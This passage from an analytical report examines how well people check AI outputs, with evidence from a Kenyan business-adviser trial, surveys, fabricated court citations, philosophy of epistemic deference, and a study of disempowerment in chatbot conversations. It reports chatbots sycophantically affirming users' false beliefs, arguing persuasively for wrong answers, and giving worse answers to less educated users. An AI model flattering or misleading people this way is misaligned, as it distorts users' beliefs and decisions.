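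Feedback affects trust. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants became wary of a faulty assistant only when they learned the correct answers. The effect of feedback on lasting skill is less clear. Liu's participants saw the solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, but their assistant had the correct solution to every problem, so they had no practice at catching its errors.

### What people retain from checking

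Trattner's Verification Learning Theory makes these ideas precise for one task, judging whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose someone claims a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial tested trained athletes. An AI correctly labels the evidence insufficient. A person can copy that verdict or check whether the trial's participants resemble the people in the claim. Only checking gives the person practice with a rule they could use on another topic.

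The theory applies when a correct explanation from another source follows every claim. It assumes that a genuine attempt to check a claim strengthens the person's memory of the rule, even if the attempt fails, and that reading the explanation without checking strengthens it much less. The memory fades between uses, but it lasts longer when checks are spread over several weeks than when they are crammed into one session.

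People check less when they think the AI is reliable. Trattner models their estimate of its reliability as

(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n),

where ρ₀ is the reliability they were told to expect, m is how many of the n verdicts so far were right, and κ is how many verdicts that initial statement is worth to them. Someone who hears that an AI is right 80% of the time, and gives this the weight of 10 verdicts, will estimate 93% after seeing 20 right answers in a row: (8 + 20) / (10 + 20). Warnings therefore wear off unless people meet errors.

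This leads to what Trattner calls the accuracy paradox, in which people may learn less from an AI that is always right than from one that sometimes errs. The difference should disappear when people cannot complete a task without checking the AI's output, for example when they must identify which change to the trial would alter the verdict. Trattner simulated these conditions, as well as a test 90 days later.

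| Practice condition | Claims checked | Later gain in unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI is always right, and people know it | 16% | Baseline |
| AI is always right, but people hear that it errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| AI errs, and people know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| AI is always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and Trattner has not yet tested the theory on people. The weakest assumption is that people learn equally from every check. Doubt might also make them check more thoroughly or read the explanation more closely, and they would then still learn more from an AI that makes mistakes, even when checking is compulsory. Beginners often learn well from worked examples, so they may learn more from explanations alone than the theory allows. The theory also has little bearing on ordinary chatbot use, where people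 rarely get a reliable explanation afterwards.

### Testing the whole loop

Surveys can't show whether AI use and weaker critical thinking reinforce each other. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys in which people who use AI more report or show weaker critical thinking. AI use may have weakened their thinking, or people who already found thinking hard may have turned to AI. A low need for cognition, meaning little enjoyment of effortful thinking, could also lead to both heavier AI use and weaker critical thinking.

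Experiments that let people choose whether to use AI have the same problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers may have wanted more help. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three surveys and interprets their falling confidence in verifying AI answers as a loss of skill. But people tend to overestimate how well they do with AI, so lower confidence could also mean better self-knowledge.

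*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give teams an AI tool at randomly chosen times, track how much the teams practised and how much they relied on the tool, and plant errors to measure how well they detected mistakes without help. Small declines would be hard to detect because a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures the square of d′, a standard measure of detection ability, only to within about 0.8. In the paper's worked example, the squared value falls by 0.37 per period. Researchers would therefore need many more cases, repeated tests or results pooled across teams. To establish that reliance and skill loss reinforce each other, they would also have to show that a decline in a team's skill led it to rely on the AI more.

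## Who gains and who loses from unequal checking?

People who check AI output badly don't always lose by using it, because on some tasks nearly all its suggestions are useful. But when people have to choose among suggestions of mixed quality, AI can help those who were already doing well and harm those who weren't. It is much less clear whether these effects differ between social groups, such as rich and poor or more and less educated people, because few studies record both how well people check and which group they belong to.

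### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The best evidence of real losses comes from a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported by Otis, Clarke and colleagues in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*). In 2023, they gave 322 randomly chosen owners an adviser based on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 received links to business training guides. Before the experiment, the owners made an average profit of about 19,600 Kenyan shillings (roughly $120) a month.

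The adviser usually answered a question with three to five numbered strategies, and owners could type a number to learn more about that strategy. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow. They then surveyed everyone about their revenue and profits four times over the following months.

The adviser had no detectable effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been performing above the median before the experiment fared very differently from those below it. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance.

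| Owners | Effect of the adviser on revenue and profits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None detected | 0.32 |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| High performers | Over 15% better | 0.09 |

A lower p-value means that chance would be less likely to produce such an effect if the adviser made no difference. The p-values here are corrected for multiple tests. The harm to low performers has the lower p-value, so it is better established than the benefit to high performers, even though the estimated benefit is larger.

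An earlier draft, Otis and colleagues (2024), gives margins of error that run from a loss of 0.15 standard deviations to a loss of 0.03 for low performers, and from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.38 for high performers. If the percentages scale in proportion, low performers lost between 3% and 16%, while high performers could have seen anything from a 2% loss to a 30% gain. A development agency that looked only at the average would have concluded that the adviser was harmless.

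### Similar advice, different choices

Both groups used the adviser in much the same way. Among owners who asked it anything, the median low performer sent 9 messages and the median high performer sent 8. The median number of suggestions was 15 in both groups, and the topics were similar. The groups differed in which suggestions they carried out.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how high performers found changes that suited their own businesses. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers. Low performers more often followed generic advice to cut prices or spend more on advertising.

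A price cut can easily lose money. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. A 10% discount halves the profit on each item, from 20 shillings to 10, so the shopkeeper must sell twice as many to earn the same amount. Selling drinks at the car wash adds a new source of profit without lowering any existing price.

The survey answers partly support this explanation. Access to the adviser made low performers about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. It had no detectable effect on how often high performers mentioned them.

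But without the adviser, high performers mentioned discounts or advertising more often than low performers (55% versus 41%). The adviser raised the low performers' rate to about 53%, close to that of the high performers, so it is hard to blame discounts and advertising in general. They may do more harm to businesses with thin profit margins, or low performers may have carried them out less well.

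Low performers may also have had less money to spend. An owner needs cash to buy gaming accessories but not to announce a discount. Otis and colleagues recorded the changes owners reported, but not the reasons for them or their cost, so they can't fully separate poor judgement from lack of money.

The researchers also changed their explanation. In the 2024 draft, they concluded that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, they find no such difference in the questions and point instead to the choice of advice. The estimated losses and gains hardly changed, so the result is more certain than the explanation for it.

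### Why weaker workers gain in other studies

Many experiments have found the opposite pattern. Otis and colleagues list studies in which AI helped people write press releases, advertising copy, consulting memos and customer-support messages better and faster. In such studies, people who had been struggling generally gained most. When software suggested replies to the customer-support workers described earlier, for instance, the inexperienced ones improved most.

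The two patterns probably differ because some tasks leave more room for bad choices than others. A support worker receives a suggested reply to a particular customer and can often send it with little change. A good suggestion helps a novice more than an expert who would have written an equally good reply alone, so the gap between them closes even though neither has judged the suggestion.

Suppose an adviser gives business owners a list of suggestions, half of which would raise profits by 10% and half of which would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks a good suggestion three times out of four gains 5% on average, while one who does so only once in four loses 5%. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of owner, the average effect is zero, as it was in Kenya.

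In this example, an owner who chose at random would break even. Owners end up worse off only if they choose worse than at random or give up better ideas of their own. They might choose badly because cutting prices is familiar advice that anyone can follow right away, so it may be tempting in the same way as the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

Better AI should reduce the losses of owners who choose poorly among its suggestions. If three-quarters of the suggestions were good, an owner who chose at random would gain 5%. The Kenyan adviser ran on a 2023 model, and a current one would probably offer fewer harmful ideas. It would still have only the information the owner typed, so it could still suggest an idea that works for other shops but would harm this one.

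The Oxford medical trial fits the same explanation because people often left out relevant conditions that the chatbots had mentioned. The study of professionals building a prediction model also fits, since an agent could make most of the choices and novices finished more of the work than experts.

Still, Kenyan shopkeepers and support workers differ in how soon they get feedback, as well as in their freedom to choose. Support workers see a customer's reaction within minutes, while an owner may wait weeks to learn whether a price cut paid off, and may never know if something else caused the change. To test directly whether choosing is the problem, researchers could give some owners the adviser's whole list and others a single suggestion that an experienced local trader had picked from it. If low performers gained from the single suggestion, their difficulty would be choosing. If they still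 lost money, it would more likely be carrying out the advice or paying for it.

### Who says they check?

If poor checking were concentrated among people with less money or education, AI could widen social inequalities. Surveys suggest that most users believe they check AI outputs. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The researchers work for Google and for the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that makes public-service advertising. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and household income.

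About 63% of respondents used generative AI. The survey asked in an open question whether people check the AI's results, and 890 gave a usable answer. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

Checking can range from rereading an answer to finding the original source. Only 25% of the 890 described comparing the answer with other sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check this way would miss errors that are hard to spot. This habit would also protect experts better than novices.

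Demographics accounted for less than 4% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and how often they thought it made mistakes. Attitudes mattered far more. People who considered AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with people who didn't consider it useful. The weak link between demographics and trust is mildly reassuring, because people who trusted AI more in the experiments described earlier also accepted more of its wrong answers. If trust varies little between rich and poor, it is unlikely to make one group much more gullible than the other.

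But the 4% figure doesn't cover checking. The survey's list of demographic questions also leaves out education, which matters most for whether people can judge an answer. Two people with the same income and trust in AI could both look up an answer, and only one might understand what they found.

### Do users get better with experience?

Logs of real conversations record what people do, but usually little about who they are. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation.

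Part of that gap arose because the two groups brought different tasks to Claude. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, such as analysing a company's finances, the gap shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the country and the type of use. People who had used Claude for longer also handed over whole tasks less often and spent more time refining their work with it.

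Anthropic suggests that people learn by using AI, in which case early adopters could build a lasting advantage. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start. People who got poor results may have left before six months, which would make the remaining group look better without anyone improving. Following the same people from the day they signed up would help separate these explanations.

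Claude itself judged which conversations were successful, so the finding is evidence that experienced users get more of what they ask for, not that they catch more errors.

The Kenyan experiment is a useful comparison because it measured financial results. About 36% of its participants already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the adviser's effect on them did not differ detectably from its effect on the others. Knowing how to use a chatbot may not help much with deciding whether to cut prices.

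Users' behaviour also varies between countries. Shao and colleagues compared Claude conversations from 19 countries using an index of how ready each government is to use AI. In countries with higher scores, more people mainly asked Claude to explain its output (a correlation of 0.54), and fewer used the output directly (−0.46). Claude taught people about equally often in every country, so the variation seems to come from the users or their tasks.

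With only 19 countries and three correlations tested, chance could explain these results. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the first correlation would narrowly miss statistical significance and the second would clearly miss it. Asking for an explanation also isn't the same as checking it. Claude's users are unusual too, particularly in countries where few people use it. Anthropic notes that early adopters with technical jobs still dominate in poorer countries, so comparing users there with users in rich countries gives only weak evidence about the two populations.

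None of this directly measures how well people of different ages, incomes or levels of education catch AI errors. To measure that, researchers would have to show the same planted errors to a representative sample and count how many each group caught.

### Do some people get worse answers?

Some users may get more errors from the AI than others, even before they check anything. The accuracy formula from the start of this report shows how this could matter. Suppose three people each accept 90% of correct answers.

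| Person | AI is right | Errors caught | Final accuracy | AI errors let through in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets good answers | 90% | 40% | 85% | 6 |
| Gets worse answers | 80% | 40% | 80% | 12 |
| Gets worse answers and checks less well | 80% | 20% | 76% | 16 |

The first two people are equally good at checking, but the second lets through twice as many errors. Someone who studied only the final results might wrongly conclude that the second person was careless.

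*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested whether models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. In one part of the study, the researchers wrote short biographies of users from the United States and Iran, in pairs that differed only in education. They gave these to three models along with factual questions. The models were least accurate for the less educated users from Iran.

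The results varied a lot between models. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test. Llama 3 did worse on science questions for every type of user it was told about, but better on questions about common misconceptions for most of them. The study shows that such bias can occur, but these models are now very old, so it provides little evidence about the size of any bias today.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined how people write rather than what they say about themselves. The researchers made 190,911 versions of English requests for writing help, based on about 174,000 requests from real users, varying features such as spelling, vocabulary and organisation. They then compared the responses of 34 open-weight models.

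The most fluent requests got substantially better responses than the least fluent ones. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did echo the request's vocabulary and style of argument, so running a request through a spellchecker would probably not help much. Someone who writes simple, loosely organised English may get a simple, loosely organised letter back, even if they used AI because they couldn't write a better one themselves.

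This was a test of writing quality, so it doesn't show that non-native speakers get more false answers. It also left out the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But fluency may affect checking too, because a person who struggles to write formal English may not notice when a letter strikes the wrong tone. (They could ask in their own language, which this study didn't test.)

### Invented cases in court

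Courts provide an unusual public record of AI errors that somebody failed to catch. When a person cites a legal case that a chatbot made up, the judge or the other side may look for the case and find that it doesn't exist. The American and worldwide counts below come from the main public list of such incidents, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the list had passed 2,000 decisions by November. Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a US-only count from June, and Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, gives one from October. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which he describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

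| Country and date | Entries | People without a lawyer | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2026 | 1,058 | About 60% | About 40% |
| United States, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |

The remaining 18% of the British entries are mixed or unclear, or involve other people, such as non-lawyers who advised one of the parties. Lee also includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that his figures don't show which group makes more mistakes.

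To compare error rates, we would need to know how many AI-assisted documents each group files. The American list has about 1.5 times as many entries for people without lawyers as for lawyers. If people without lawyers had filed three times as many of these documents as lawyers, their error rate would be about half the lawyers' rate. If they had filed a third as many, their error rate would be about 4.5 times the lawyers' rate.

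People without lawyers seem to use AI a lot, though nobody has the full numbers. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of civil lawsuits filed this year in two California counties. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI-assisted writing. That share is uncertain because legal documents contain so much standard wording that AI use is difficult to detect.

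The lists also depend on who gets caught. Charlotin says his list doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. By Vaquill AI's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers may be using AI more, but judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases.

The hundreds of lawyers on the list show that expertise doesn't help people who don't use it. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and lawyers have the training and a professional duty to do it. Their failure resembles that of the data scientist who let agents write his code and ran out of time to read it.

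Other legal errors need more expertise to catch. Hicks distinguishes four kinds of mistake:

- An invented case, which anyone can catch with a free search tool.
- A real case that doesn't support the claim, which takes a careful reading to catch.
- A real case that a later court has overturned, which usually takes a paid research service to catch.
- A weak argument, such as giving up a point unnecessarily, which takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

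The public lists mostly count the first kind, which is the easiest for an untrained person to catch. They may therefore miss much of the disadvantage of having no lawyer. A person could look up every case in an AI-written claim, find that they all exist, and still lose because the AI abandoned their best point.

Money matters more clearly here than in the other evidence. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's list for Stanford Law School, says most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so it is "no wonder" that people representing themselves depend on free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). A wealthier person can pay someone else to check AI outputs, so even if both people's tools made the same mistakes, the person without a lawyer would have fewer ways to find them.

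Courts seem to fine lawyers more often than people without lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that courts had ordered at least 24 people without lawyers to pay since the second half of 2023. Vaquill AI found 158 American entries involving lawyers and a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. The counts come from different dates, and judges often have other reasons for a penalty. People without lawyers also risk damaging their own case, and lists of fines don't record that harm.

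### The knowledge-gap hypothesis

Long before AI, people worried that new sources of information would help the advantaged most. In 1970, the American researchers Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis. It holds that when the media bring more information into a society, people of higher social and economic status tend to absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows even though everyone may learn something.

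They gave several reasons. Better-educated people tend to read more easily, know more about the subject already, have more acquaintances to discuss it with, and be more likely to seek out the information. AI removes some of these barriers, since a chatbot can explain a contract in simple words at any hour. But people still need prior knowledge to judge its answers.

The Kenyan experiment fits this reasoning about prior knowledge, if success in business reflects knowing what works. Both groups received similar advice, and the owners who had been doing well made better use of it. However, the hypothesis predicts only that the low performers would gain more slowly, and they ended up worse off than they would have been without the advice. An owner who acts on unsuitable advice can lose money, whereas failing to understand a newspaper article usually does no harm.

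But the experiment didn't compare social classes. About 90% of the participants had at least started college, and the researchers recruited them all through online advertisements. The experiment classed owners as high or low performers by how well their businesses were doing, regardless of their education. The results may therefore reflect differences in business skill more than differences in status.

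In the customer-support study, AI reduced the gap between experienced and inexperienced workers, so the hypothesis can't hold for every use of AI. It seems most likely to hold where people must choose among suggestions, and least likely where they can use a good suggestion without changing it.

Gaps in AI use are growing between countries but shrinking between American states, according to figures that cover only Anthropic's products. The 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 48% of use, adjusted for population, up from 45% in Anthropic's previous report. Within the United States, the share of the ten highest-using states fell from 40% to 38%.

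Equal access alone wouldn't resolve this, because everyone in the Kenyan group with the adviser had the same free access. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to give AI at random to people with different incomes and levels of education, for both narrow and open-ended tasks, and follow them long enough to see whether the gap in their results grows. They would also need to plant some errors in the AI's answers, to tell whether people who fell behind had received worse answers or had checked them less well.

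## When does dependence on AI become a loss of control?

People can rely on an AI whose outputs they cannot check and still keep control, just as they do with doctors and engineers. They start to lose control when they no longer notice what they have handed over, when they cannot take it back, or when the AI decides what matters to them as well as what is true.

### The case for dependence

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defence of relying on others in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Life is too short for him to look into all of these beliefs, and he lacks the ability to check some of them. For example, he struggled with first-year calculus, so he cannot read the work that supports his belief in relativity.

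Suppose a cardiologist has evidence that a drug is safe, and a patient has only evidence that the cardiologist has done the necessary study. Hardwig concludes that the patient has good reasons to believe the drug is safe, even though those reasons concern the cardiologist and don't strengthen the evidence for the drug's safety. If we denied this, we would have to say that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more.

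Hardwig then concludes, more strongly, that a layperson should usually not make up their own mind on matters of expertise. A patient who reads up on an illness and makes their own diagnosis replaces a better judgement with a worse one. A layperson can raise objections, but the expert is better placed to decide whether they are sound. He allows exceptions where the layperson has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. The earlier calculation in which a novice did best by deferring to a more accurate AI is a numerical version of this argument.

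The argument does not automatically apply to chatbots. Hardwig thinks of an expert as someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and holds that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot's accurate summary of a clinical trial meets this condition because the chain ends with the researchers who ran the trial. If the chatbot invents a trial, nobody has the evidence, but the answer may look the same to the reader.

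Some philosophers think an AI can be an authority if it is reliable enough in the relevant field, a view described in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026). *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats authority as relative to a person and a subject. It favours a definition on which an authority must be in a much better position than the person to know about the subject, and the person must correctly believe that it can help them. The same chatbot could therefore be an authority on cancer for a patient but not for an oncologist, and the two should treat its answers differently.

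Others worry that people grant this authority too easily. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that we don't usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as authorities, although they help us know things. Many people treat chatbots that way, and the paper argues that this is partly because chatbots seem human. One of its examples is an AI-enabled washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner can learn to add ten minutes, but a chatbot's errors seldom follow such a simple pattern.

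### Choosing whom to believe

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objected that Hardwig makes a layperson's trust look blind. He asked how a novice could have good reasons to believe one expert over another when the two disagree. *Coordinated Use* reports that the philosopher Hauswald has since posed the same problem for a user who gets different answers from two apparently reliable AI systems. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. All five are harder to use with a chatbot.

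A novice usually can't judge an expert's technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly to almost anything, and argued persuasively for false answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, so their debating performance is weak evidence of expertise. A layperson can still check the parts of an argument that need no special training, such as whether the figures add up or a cited document contains the quoted sentence.

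Credentials show that other experts have judged someone competent. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a test score, but a high score may not carry over to ordinary use, as the Oxford medical trial showed. Test results help a layperson most when the test resembles what they want to use the AI for. The layperson must also trust whoever ran the test, which extends their dependence without ending it, as Hardwig says of checking one expert by asking another.

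Laypeople can often find out about an expert's interests without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. AI developers have interests too, such as keeping their users. But nearly every commercial developer shares that interest, so knowing about it rarely helps anyone choose between chatbots. The resulting bias may also be harder to spot than a drug company's, which favours the same drug whoever reads the report. A sycophantic chatbot favours whatever its user already thinks, and to the user this looks like confirmation.

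Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a driver who can't repair a car can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. People can test a chatbot this way when results appear quickly. But a good record on recipes is weak evidence of reliability on tax law, developers often replace their models, and many answers never lead to a result that people can check.

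Specialists can question a chatbot on their own subject and see at once where it fails, and laypeople can ask them what they found. Track records and relevant independent tests therefore remain the most useful evidence for someone who can't judge an answer directly.

### When several models agree

Users can easily ask a second chatbot to check the first, but its agreement supports the first one's answer only if it could have avoided the first one's mistake. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Hearing an opinion from a thousand of them gives no more reason to accept it than hearing it from the guru alone.

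He makes the point precisely with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Suppose that source X accepts a claim H. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(X accepts H | H is true) / P(X accepts H | H is false).

If source Y then accepts H as well, we multiply by

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H and H is false).

When Y is as likely to agree with X's mistakes as with X's correct answers, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, its agreement adds no evidence as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

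Two hypothetical chatbots each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent, if the second chatbot repeats 60% of the first one's errors, and if it repeats all of them.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Partly shared | 72 | 12 | 16 | 86% |
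| Identical | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

Someone who assumes that two chatbots make errors independently will be 94% sure of an answer they share, when it may be only 80% likely to be right. Adding a third or fourth chatbot with identical errors would make the agreement look more impressive without making the answer more likely to be right.

Disagreement is more useful because it proves that one of the chatbots is wrong, although not which one. But the chatbots disagree less often as their errors overlap more. Disagreement exposes 16 of the first chatbot's 20 errors if the errors are independent, 8 if they are partly shared and none if they are identical.

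Chatbots from different companies may well make the same errors, since they learn from much of the same public text and may search the same web pages. The overlap in errors probably varies by subject and could be large where most writing repeats a popular myth. A more independent source is a better check, such as the original document, a practical test, or a specialist who looks at the case before seeing the AI's answer.

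### When surrender makes sense

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. They think deferring to a system may even be the best choice where it is statistically better than people, for instance at assessing risks or handling large amounts of data. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article about their research, also accepts deferring to AI on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate.

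Deferring to a chatbot that is more accurate on average is hard to dispute as a general policy, but the chatbot may still be less accurate than the user on some kinds of question. Suppose it is right on 99% of 900 common questions and 60% of 100 unusual ones, while the user is right 70% of the time on both kinds. The user would get 951 right answers by always deferring and 700 by never deferring. But 40 of the chatbot's 49 errors fall on the unusual questions, where the user's own judgement is better. A user who could tell the two kinds apart could defer only on the common questions and get 961 right.

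Human experts often admit when they are unsure or send people to a colleague. AI "carries few markers of doubt", Shaw says in the Wharton Executive Education article. People may also not notice that they have deferred to AI, whereas a patient who visits a doctor knows that they have asked someone else for a judgement. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot reported an average confidence of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

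Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, argue that Shaw and Nave's theory captures something important but has significant problems. They prefer the idea of a "System 0", in which AI shapes the material people think about before they start thinking. If they are right, checking an answer may come too late to restore control. Someone who asks a chatbot for three career options could verify every fact about all three and never consider a fourth.

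Questions of value also limit how far people should depend on AI. Hardwig restricts his argument for relying on experts to claims for which there is evidence. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation succeeds and how long recovery takes, but whether an extra year of life is worth months of pain depends on what the patient cares about. A chatbot could help someone work out what they want, as a friend or priest might, but the danger is that they adopt its view instead of forming their own.

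Philosophers use "epistemic agency" to mean the capacity to form beliefs for reasons and take responsibility for them. Dependence need not weaken this capacity. Hardwig thinks trying to be independent in everything would be irrational, but he also writes, "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy." People make that choice when they let an AI handle their tax return so that they have time to study their medical options, but not when they accept the first treatment a chatbot lists without deciding to rely on the chatbot.

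### Deference and disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to find this kind of loss in real conversations. The researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that one of three things has gone wrong. They illustrate these with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

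- Their beliefs are inaccurate. An AI leads them to think that the forest is degraded scrubland, when it is home to endangered species.
- Their value judgements aren't authentic. They care about the forest, but the AI pressures them into putting the economy first.
- Their actions don't match their values. They want to protect the forest, but have no time to write to the authorities, and the comment that the AI drafts for them misstates their position.

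Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them, so Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to one of the three distortions. They treat lost skills the same way, so a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

Only the first distortion involves factual errors, so a person could catch every factual error an AI made and still end up acting on its values or sending words they don't mean. Most studies of checking measure how often people catch errors, which would not reveal either problem.

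The definition is incomplete because it is based only on outcomes. Suppose the person submits the AI's comment about the forest without reading it, and the comment happens to say what they think. Under this definition they are not disempowered, but they would have submitted the comment even if it had argued for the opposite. If control includes understanding a result well enough to take responsibility for it, they didn't have control.

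### How often it happens

A Claude model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements and actions, each on a scale from none to severe. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000.

The rates were much higher in personal matters than in software development, where less than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for both health and wellness and society and culture.

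When the AI risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by enthusiastically agreeing with what they already thought, for example that colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. The AI rarely invented facts, and the false belief often came from the user, so skill at spotting made-up facts would help little. In the cases involving actions, people commonly asked for complete scripts, including messages to partners, and seemed to use them unchanged.

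AI's potential to disempower people is different from measured harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of doctors, who control access to prescription drugs and shape what patients understand about their own health, but use that power for the patient's good most of the time. Similarly, someone who copies a message from an AI may find that it expresses exactly what they meant.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some people regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably underestimates, because people may never notice a distortion or may not return to the chatbot to report it.

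Labelling mistakes could push the figures the other way. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as having severe potential to distort beliefs, about two-thirds of the conversations in that category would be mislabelled.

The low rate for software is also partly due to the study's method. An initial filter removed purely technical conversations, and the rating guide assumes that help with technical tasks doesn't reduce a person's control over their actions. A novice who accepted a whole data analysis without understanding it would probably not count toward the rate. The study is therefore much better evidence about personal life than about work.

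The researchers analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, which is unsurprising because regret was one of those signs.

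Training a model on such ratings could encourage more of these conversations, just as it can reward convincing mistakes. But people rated whole conversations, so some may simply have liked getting a useful draft. Nobody knows how the same raters would have scored a reply that challenged them.

### Is unequal checking unjust?

Differences in people's ability to check AI outputs are not unjust in themselves. Any society with specialists will have such differences, since an oncologist, for example, is a novice in contract law.

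The stronger complaint is about results, including the risk of bad ones. Two patients might receive the same correct advice from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time. The first, with help from a cousin who is a doctor, would catch 60% of its errors, while the second would catch 20%. Both are fine today, but over 100 answers the chatbot would mislead the first patient twice on average and the second four times. That difference in risk can be unfair even if neither patient is ever harmed.

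The cause of a person's dependence on AI partly determines whether it is unfair. Someone who could check the AI's outputs but doesn't bother has a weaker complaint than someone who never had the chance to study or can't pay for a lawyer.

It is harder to say whether any injustice would remain if the AI never made a mistake. The second patient would still be less able to question the advice or explain it to their family. That is a loss, but hardly an injustice if they chose to rely on the chatbot and could have asked a person for reasons. The case for calling it an injustice is stronger when someone else imposes the AI's decision. A benefits claimant who can't understand or challenge a refusal is subject to a power they can't contest, even if the refusal is correct. An employer also wrongs staff by making them sign off AI work they can't check and then blaming them for its errors.

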